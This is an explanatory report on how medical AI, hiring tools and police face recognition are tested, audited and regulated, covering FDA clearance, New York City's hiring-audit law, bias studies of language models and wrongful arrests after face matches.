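A few other trials have measured patients' health directly. In Taiwan, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues randomised almost 16,000 hospital patients in a trial of AI that reads electrocardiograms and alerts doctors to people at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomised about 600 emergency patients whom a sepsis warning system had flagged. When doctors and pharmacists could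 see the warning, patients got antibiotics in a median of 2.3 hours rather than 3.0, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks.

The Cleveland trial took place when MetroHealth used Epic's original model, which performed badly in Michigan. A mediocre model can apparently help if a pharmacist is ready to act on its alerts. Accuracy tests alone could therefore lead a hospital to reject a useful model, or to adopt an accurate one that achieves nothing because everyone ignores it.

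The evidence for Bayesian Health's newly cleared tool is somewhere in between. epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026) reports fewer deaths and shorter stays at hospitals that have used it. In the best-known study of the Johns Hopkins system behind it, patients died less often if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That study was not randomised, and clinicians may respond faster to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat.

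### Chatbots that give medical advice

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA issued new guidance on decision software. *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (McCarty, 2026) reports that generative AI had largely escaped the agency's oversight until then. The FDA regulates products by their intended use, and companies usually offer general chatbots as sources of information, not as tools for diagnosis. The 2016 exemption covers only software for professionals, but the FDA did not specify in its January guidance how it will treat chatbots for patients.

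Giving good medical advice takes more than medical knowledge. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. When chatbots were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who used the same chatbots did so in less than 35 percent of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Chatbot users left out important details or overlooked correct suggestions. The models dated from 2024. Current ones have more medical knowledge and produce better questions, so the gap may have narrowed, but exam scores don't measure it.

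Results with trained staff are more encouraging. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI also had an interest in the result.

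The FDA has cleared at least one product in which patients talk to a language model. UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, helps adults with diabetes adjust their insulin under a plan set by their doctor. The language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. This design makes the dose calculation, which is the dangerous part, easy to test. It would not work for a chatbot meant to answer any question, because no test could cover every conversation.

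A fixed approval suits a medical chatbot badly. The company that sells the chatbot often rents the underlying model from another developer, who may update the model without asking. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that performance can also drift without any deliberate change.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and leaves open which chatbots count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's paper would grade risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a mistake could be. Advice on a poison ivy rash would rank low and advice on chest pain high, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the grade.

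The paper compares testing chatbots to training doctors, who also cannot face every possible case before they qualify. A chatbot would first take standard tests of what it knows, how it handles emergencies and whether it says when it is uncertain. It would fail if it sent everyone to the emergency department or sent too few people there. It would then be tested in more realistic use. Depending on the risk, this could range from running it on stored cases, or silently without its answers being used, to a prospective study. After sale, the company would repeat the tests and have clinicians review samples of real conversations.

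The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for this monitoring. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly favours the trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of the software, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies obtain clearance, and the trade would save its clients money. Its argument is sound for hospital software, because staff record what happens to patients, but much weaker for software that patients use at home. If a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to rest, the company may never learn the outcome. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before and been reluctant to make them.

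### What a standard for medical AI would contain

Hospitals already have some templates. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, publishes a "model card" for developers to state a tool's intended use, training data, test results and known limits. In 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also asked hospitals, in voluntary guidance, to validate tools locally, monitor them and report safety problems.

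A federal transparency rule goes further for some products. Since January 2025, it has required companies that supply certified health-record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they provide with it, including whether anyone outside the company has tested the tool. This is useful because hospitals need to see how a model was tested in order to judge it. But the rule requires only disclosure, not good performance, so a developer can comply by stating that nobody has done an outside test. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement to reduce the burden on developers.

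A fuller standard would specify what these documents leave open. For a sepsis alert, the claim would be that it finds cases before staff have ordered antibiotics or cultures. The developer would report what share of all cases the alert finds, counting those that arise too early for it to produce a score, and how many false alerts nurses receive for each true one. Each hospital would run the tool without showing staff its alerts, set its own threshold within national limits, and send its results to a shared register. Large buyers such as the Department of Veterans Affairs could make this a condition of purchase. The FDA would let a clearance lapse if the developer did not supply the promised evidence, and a hospital would switch off the alert if its performance fell below an agreed level. For a chatbot, the developer of the underlying model would have to give notice of updates, and the seller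 would repeat its tests before patients used the new version.

Trials could settle much of the dispute about benefit, and some would be quick. About one in ten sepsis patients in the study by Wong and colleagues died in hospital. A trial would need roughly 27,000 sepsis patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10 to 9 percent. The three Boston-area hospitals had 1,049 cases in 11 weeks, so a hundred similar hospitals would have 27,000 in about two months. Switching the alert on in randomly chosen hospitals, instead of for randomly chosen patients, might require five times as many cases, but the trial would still take less than a year.

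Demanding such a trial for all 1,614 devices would be wasteful, since many only measure an organ or sharpen an image. A reasonable compromise is to require one for the first product in each important use, such as predicting sepsis or sorting mammograms, and to let makers of later products show that theirs are at least as accurate in the hospitals that buy them. New products would still be compared with earlier ones, as under 510(k), but the chain of comparisons would begin with a product shown to help patients.

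## Employment and whether an audit can show that a hiring tool is fair and valid

American employers can generally start using a hiring tool without anything like the FDA's review. Since July 2023, New York City has had a weaker requirement that employers who rely heavily on such a tool publish an independent audit of it every year. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that news outlets reported companies would have to prove their software was not sexist or racist, and that one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Critics of the law say that the audits measure the wrong thing and that employers can easily avoid them.

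### What the tools do

Most hiring tools sort applications by comparing each résumé with the job description and giving it a score, a rank or a label such as "strong match". *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the research, describes other tools that write to candidates, draft interview questions or summarise transcripts. In the newest tools, an AI voice agent interviews candidates and follows up on their answers.

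A person usually makes the final decision, but may look only at the applicants whom the software ranks highest.

### Calculating an impact ratio

Audits of hiring tools rely mainly on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 21 of 100 from group B:

selection rates = 60 ÷ 200 = 30 percent and 21 ÷ 100 = 21 percent

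impact ratio for group B = 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70

Under the "four-fifths rule", which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

A ratio of 0.70 looks bad, but with so few applicants it could be luck. The tool passed 81 of the 300 applicants, or 27 percent. If it treated both groups alike, the difference between their rates would typically vary by about:

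√(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points

The observed difference is 9 points, or 1.66 standard errors, which is below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten.

Large employers have the opposite problem. If a tool passes 30 percent of 20,000 applicants from one group and 27 percent of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold. But chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. At equal rates, another 300 people from the second group would have passed. An audit should report both the ratio and the margin of error.

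### Why a random tool would pass

Software that ignored the résumés and picked people at random would do very well in an audit of 30,000 applicants. Each group would pass at almost the same rate, so the impact ratio would be close to 1. (With only 300 applicants, it would fall below 0.8 for one group or the other more than a quarter of the time, purely by luck.)

A hiring tool that picks applicants at random would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. If 90 of the 300 applicants would do the job well, 81 random picks would include about 24 of them. A good tool might pick 50 of them and could still have exactly the same impact ratio, so validity needs a separate test.

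It is difficult to test whether a hiring tool predicts job performance, because employers only see how well someone works if they hire them. One approach, similar to a hospital's silent trial, is to score every applicant, hide the scores from recruiters, hire in the usual way, and compare the scores with job performance a year later. The employer could also interview some randomly chosen low scorers to see whether the tool would have missed good candidates. Managers' ratings are a poor measure of performance if the managers are biased, so sales, errors or time in the job may be better. Some critics doubt that anyone can predict an individual's future well enough to justify hiring decisions based on such predictions.

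### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor check it each year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

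The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under another law. The auditor does not have to look at age or disability, or test whether the tool predicts anything. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

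For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large difference at the top of the list. For example, if two groups each have 500 applicants and 250 in each score above the median, the audit gives a ratio of 1. But if the recruiter interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those come from one group and 10 from the other, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

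Employers also decide whether the law applies to them, so two companies could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits in late 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. They had up to 30 minutes to search each employer's website and job listings. Across 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, it found 14 reports and 12 notices.

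The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used the tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a company that has nothing to audit from one that is ignoring the law.

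Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. Daily fines for one violation, at the maximum rate, total $547,500 over a year, but a discrimination lawsuit that draws on a published audit could cost far more.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53 percent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found nine such ratios among 386, or about 2 percent. Much of the difference may come from counting audits rather than individual ratios. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, so if low ratios were scattered at random, about half of the reports would have at least one. A single low ratio in a long report may therefore be due to chance, especially for a small group.

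Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the calculation. For example, if 28 of 100 applicants known to belong to group B pass, compared with 30 percent of group A, the ratio is 0.93. But if another 40 applicants did not state their race, and all of them belonged to group B and failed, the group's true rate would be 28 in 140, or 20 percent, and the ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 in this worst case. When they assumed, more realistically, that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

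Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law lets companies that use the same tool pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. An auditor may use test data if there are too few real cases, and 16 percent of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the results were not evidence about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave such choices largely to auditors, who decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

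### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, relied mostly on complaints. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

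The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department blamed limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but would not set up a process to look for violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

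Enforcement may improve because the department now has a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. But better enforcement of this law would mostly produce more audits of the same kind.

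### Language models and matched résumés

An impact ratio cannot show why two groups pass at different rates, because their members have different résumés. Researchers can isolate the effect of race or sex by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 such pairs for real entry-level jobs. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443:

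gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

For comparison, an experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names. All 13 models released later either showed no significant gap by race or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

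The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for a trend rests on a single model from 2023. The researchers also required one-word answers and turned off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, so a commercial product built on the same models might behave differently. Results also depend on the type of model. In a 2024 study at the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of the tests.

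A gap of a few percentage points can satisfy or break the four-fifths rule, depending on how high the selection rates are. If 30 percent of one group and 27 percent of the other get interviews, the ratio is 0.90. If the rates are 9 and 6 percent, the ratio is 0.67, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.80.

Tests with matched résumés cannot replace impact ratios. A tool that marks down every gap in employment would treat "Emily" and "Greg" identically when their résumés matched, but it could still reject women more often, because they take more career breaks to look after children. Impact ratios can also miss an unreliable tool. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares ordinary one-step screening with a system in which an AI agent for the applicant talks to an AI agent for the employer. The two methods passed similar numbers of applications but not the same ones, and some selections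 changed when the researchers repeated the same procedure. The résumés were artificial, so the experiment cannot show which method chose better. Even if every group passes at the same rate, an applicant has a reasonable complaint if the result depends on which run was counted.

### When AI conducts the interview

The strongest evidence that AI can improve hiring comes from a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) randomly assigned about 67,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed the interviews and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

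Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants assigned to an AI interviewer were 12 percent more likely to get a job offer than those assigned to a person. If 9 in every 100 applicants assigned to a person got an offer, about 10 in every 100 assigned to the AI would. The AI group was also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. The people hired from that group were no less productive than those hired from the other. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. The AI's interviews were more consistent than people's and gathered more information relevant to hiring.

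Because job starts and one-month retention rose by almost the same amount, people who started were about as likely to stay as before. The company therefore seems to have found a larger number of suitable workers among its applicants, rather than better workers. This benefits the employer and the people who would otherwise not have been hired. But the AI only collected information for human recruiters, so the result is weak support for software that ranks or rejects people.

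*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to testing selection. In two field experiments on a recruitment platform, some candidates reached the shortlist partly through an AI interview and others on their résumés alone. The final human interviewers did not know how each candidate had been shortlisted. Candidates shortlisted with the AI interview had a pass rate 17.5 percentage points higher in one experiment and 20 points higher in the other. These estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of about 1 to 34 points and −3 to 43 points, and passing an interview does not show that someone will do the job well. Some applicants also dropped out when asked to do an AI interview. The researchers think these people were less motivated, but note that such interviews shift the burden of screening from companies to applicants.

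### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs. He sued in 2023. Discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday sells software to them, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue the company. In 2024 it allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it let other applicants over 40 join the age claims.

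In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), including disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, a California company, had argued that the state's civil-rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

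The court has not decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. Mobley's lawyers can demand data and internal documents that New York audits don't have to include. The case could show how one widely used tool treats different groups, unless a confidential settlement ends it first.

### The federal retreat

Federal law has traditionally linked fairness to validity. Under the Civil Rights Act, a hiring practice can be illegal if it has a "disparate impact", meaning that it excludes one group more than another, even unintentionally. The law firm Hinckley Allen describes a three-step test. The applicant first shows that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that excludes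 fewer people. An employer whose tool has a low impact ratio therefore needs evidence that the tool works.

The Trump administration is dismantling federal enforcement of this rule. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said the agency would "fully and robustly comply" with the president's 2025 order against disparate-impact cases. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of the rule was unconstitutional. That interpretation includes the 1978 guidelines, which set out the four-fifths rule and explain how to show that a test is job-related.

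Under the department's approach, selection methods would be presumed job-related, and an employer would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices "with no plausible job-relatedness", according to Mondaq. A tool that chose at random might fail this test, but a vendor could give a plausible rationale for almost any other tool without collecting evidence. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders have objected that the Supreme Court has long enforced the rule without finding it unconstitutional, and that the department relied heavily on an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

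Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. The government planned to make the change final in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC also wants to stop collecting yearly figures on the race and sex of companies' workers (ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026)). New York's audits use the categories from that data collection, so the city may have to define its own.

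The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue under it, but without help from the agency that was best able to investigate for them.

### State laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court temporarily blocked it in April 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement without that duty. The replacement mainly requires notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

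Holland & Knight (2026) explain that a new provision of the law voids contract terms that make one company cover the cost of another's discrimination. A vendor of hiring tools could no longer use its contract to make employers pay for discrimination the vendor caused.

California and Illinois have kept rules about the effects of AI. Since October 2025, California's regulations have explicitly applied its employment-discrimination law to automated tools and required employers to keep related records for four years. An employer that has tested its tool for bias can use the results in its defence. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a stand-in for race. It also requires them to tell applicants about the AI. Neither state requires a published audit, but both give employers a better reason to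 test than New York does, because a tool with discriminatory results can be illegal in either state.

### What a standard for hiring tools would contain

The claim would have to be specific to a job. For a warehouse job, the claim might be that applicants the tool ranks in the top fifth are more likely than others to meet their targets after six months. The developer would have to show this with data from similar jobs, and each large employer would check it on its own staff.

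The audit would report impact ratios at the cut-off that recruiters use, with margins of error and the number of applicants whose group is unknown. It would cover age and disability as well as race and sex. The auditor would submit matched résumés to find unequal treatment, repeat some runs to see whether the same people passed, and test résumés containing hidden instructions to the software. Because recruiters may follow a biased suggestion, the auditor would compare the final shortlists as well as the software's scores.

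Every employer that uses software to rank or reject applicants would have to register the software, however much weight the employer claims to give the results. This would end the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues encountered. The city or state would keep all the audits in one public place, with the version number of each tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. It would also choose the auditor, so that employers could not pick a lenient one. If a tool had a low ratio, the employer would have to prove that the tool is valid and look for an equally good alternative. Employers would have to stop using any tool with no evidence of validity, whatever its ratio.

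Experiments could settle much of the dispute over validity. An employer could randomly assign each vacancy to be filled either from the tool's shortlist or in the usual way, then compare the new employees a year later. If 60 percent of the tool's choices and 50 percent of the others did well, the employer would need about 390 hires by each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few employers hire 780 people a year for the same job, but a vendor with hundreds of customers could combine their results.

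Such experiments would not settle which of two tools to use when the more accurate one also rejects more people from one group. The traditional legal test favours the other tool only if it is equally effective. Currently, if that tool is slightly less effective, the employer usually decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups.

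## Surveillance and whether accuracy is enough

A more accurate hiring tool normally benefits the employer and most applicants. Critics of police surveillance doubt that this is true of face matching. They complain that its errors harm innocent people and that a system without errors could be even more dangerous. Police and vendors usually answer with test results, which address only the complaint about errors. For example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition to governments, announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest test of database searches.

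### Templates, scores and thresholds

Face-matching software finds the face in a photograph and uses a neural network to turn it into a template, a list of numbers describing the face. Two photographs of one person should produce similar templates even if the lighting and expression differ. The software calculates a similarity score for two templates and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) notes that the system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy.

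A match score measures how similar two templates are. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 after software reported a 93 percent match between him and a suspect, but that score did not mean he was 93 percent likely to be the suspect. He is now suing several police agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the face at the camera and the owner's stored template. A police search compares one photograph with every face in a database, so it has many more chances to go wrong. Some searches return only candidates whose similarity scores are above a threshold. Others return a fixed number, perhaps eight, however low the scores are. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight are innocent, and Grother puts the algorithm's false-alarm rate in that situation at 100 percent. Grother also describes how a user of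 Clearview AI, a search engine for faces, can lower the threshold when a search finds nobody. In the example, lowering it from 45 to 42 returns two leads.

### How good the software has become

Grother added a portrait from 2004 to a database of photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs of the same face. Current algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was in shadow or in profile. Grother concludes that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is reasonable. Exceptions remain, such as identical twins, who make up about 0.7 percent of Americans.

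Police often cannot meet these conditions. A camera on a shop ceiling films the top of a head, and a thief may wear a cap. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting and bad camera angles make the software miss true matches, and that under-exposure causes misses particularly for people with dark skin. Age matters too. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men when the stored photograph showed them as young teenagers ten years earlier.

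A poor image can lead a face recognition system to implicate a stranger, as well as to miss a thief who might then escape. Grother shows that a face only 32 pixels by 24 can get a high similarity score against someone else's photograph, and that turning the head can raise the rate of both false matches and misses. A police force that sets its match threshold using passport-style portraits may therefore get more false matches than it expects from security footage.

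### Differences between groups

In 2019 NIST measured the error rates of face recognition algorithms by sex, age and country of birth. False matches were more common among women, Africans, East Asians, the old and the very young, though algorithms varied widely. NIST says these differences occur even in pristine photographs, so better cameras will not remove them. It says they can arise when a group is under-represented in the training images.

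False-match rates in face recognition can differ greatly between demographic groups. One 2023 algorithm falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. These are extreme groups for a single algorithm, and NIST makes the test harder by pairing people of similar age and background. Some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates for Chinese faces, which suggests that developers can narrow the gaps with suitable training data.

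The people in the database matter as well. In Grother's example, it holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The algorithm falsely matches 1 in 100,000 pairs within the first group, 1 in 10 million within the second, and none across groups. If police search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database:

first group: 1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 200 false matches

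second group: 1,000 × 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 8 false matches

When police arrest and photograph one group more often than others, they add more of its members to the database, which produces more false matches for that group even if the algorithm stays the same.

### When most alerts are wrong

Suppose cameras at a large station scan 100,000 people, of whom 10 are wanted. The system recognises 90 percent of the wanted people and falsely matches one in every thousand of the others:

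correct alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

share of alerts that are right = 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8 percent

A vendor could truthfully say that this system clears 99.9 percent of innocent people, yet officers who acted on every alert would stop 11 innocent people for each wanted person.

The result depends heavily on the false-match rate. If it were 3 in a million, the system would produce a false alert on about one day in three, and 97 percent of its alerts would be right. London's Metropolitan Police reports a rate close to this. In the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces with live cameras, got about 2,000 alerts and classed 10 of them as false. The base-rate argument is therefore a strong objection to a system with a badly chosen threshold, but not to every use of face matching. London's figures still leave some doubt, because eight of the ten people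 wrongly flagged were Black and nobody knows how many wanted people the cameras missed.

A larger database makes false matches more likely. For a simple algorithm, when the numbers are small:

chance of a false match per search ≈ faces in the database × false-match rate per comparison

Grother applies this to a casino that looks for 500 known cheats with a false-match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false matches. With the same algorithm and 1.2 billion images, the size of the collection behind Mobile Fortify, a single search would produce about 1,200. For only one search in a thousand to produce a false match, the rate per comparison would have to be about one in a trillion. These estimates are rough because some algorithms keep false alarms nearly constant as the database grows, and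 ICE may search only part of the collection. But the difference in scale means that good results with a London watchlist of some 16,000 people would be weak evidence of how well Mobile Fortify works, even though NEC supplies both systems.

### False alarms in shops and schools

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face matching from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company never tested the system's accuracy before using it, used poor-quality images, and ran it in hundreds of stores without telling customers. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed people, searched them, told them to leave or called the police, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

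In December 2023 the FTC barred Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance and ordered it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped the programme years earlier. The case supports relying on existing law, since the FTC needed no AI statute. It also shows the drawback of doing so, because the order came 11 years after the first scans.

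Weapon-detection software has the same base-rate problem. In October 2025 a detection system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a 16-year-old's empty crisp packet as a possible gun. School security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal, who had not seen the cancellation, reported the alert, and police handcuffed the boy at gunpoint. The vendor, Omnilert, said its process had worked as intended. That was true in a narrow sense, because the software was meant to pass possible guns to a person for checking, but the system as a whole had failed.

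New York City tried AI weapon scanners in its subway in 2024. In 2,749 scans they found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms, so 9 percent of the alerts were right.

### Wrongful arrests

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026) reported "over a dozen" recent US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition. There is no official count.

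Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent longer in jail than most of the others. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false identity to take money from banks. Face-recognition software matched an image of the suspect to Lipps, and a detective agreed after comparing the image with her driving-licence and social-media photographs. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Lipps, then 50, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota.

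Her lawyer there obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee, more than a thousand miles away, when the frauds happened. Prosecutors dropped the case, and she got out on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car. In September 2026 she sued Fargo and the detective for $10 million. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports her allegation that police treated the match as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, without corroborating evidence.

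More accurate software might have spared Lipps, but an ordinary check of her whereabouts would have too. The same is true of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested over a fraudulent cheque in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his lawsuit that the department's own policy allowed officers to use a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity from the suit.

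In Reno, a casino's facial recognition system identified a customer, Jason Killinger, as a man the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested Killinger even though he had several documents in his own name. The city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers, according to Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. A police department with careful rules for its own software can still arrest people based on a match from another organization's system.

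The dozen or so known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches police run, as vendors can fairly point out. Clearview AI said in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system alone. But most searches don't lead to an arrest, so the useful comparison is with the number of arrests that followed a match, which nobody counts. The known cases are also a minimum, because some defendants never learn that police used face recognition, and an innocent person with no alibi may plead guilty to get a shorter sentence.

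### What is known about Mobile Fortify

The government has published no accuracy figures for Mobile Fortify, the app that immigration agents use on the street. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) inventory entry for the app, *Mobile Fortify*, listed testing as unfinished and operator training, monitoring, independent review, a fail-safe and an appeal process as still in progress months after agents had begun using it. In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office found that the department's inventory contained the required information, but the entries give little detail about how its enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

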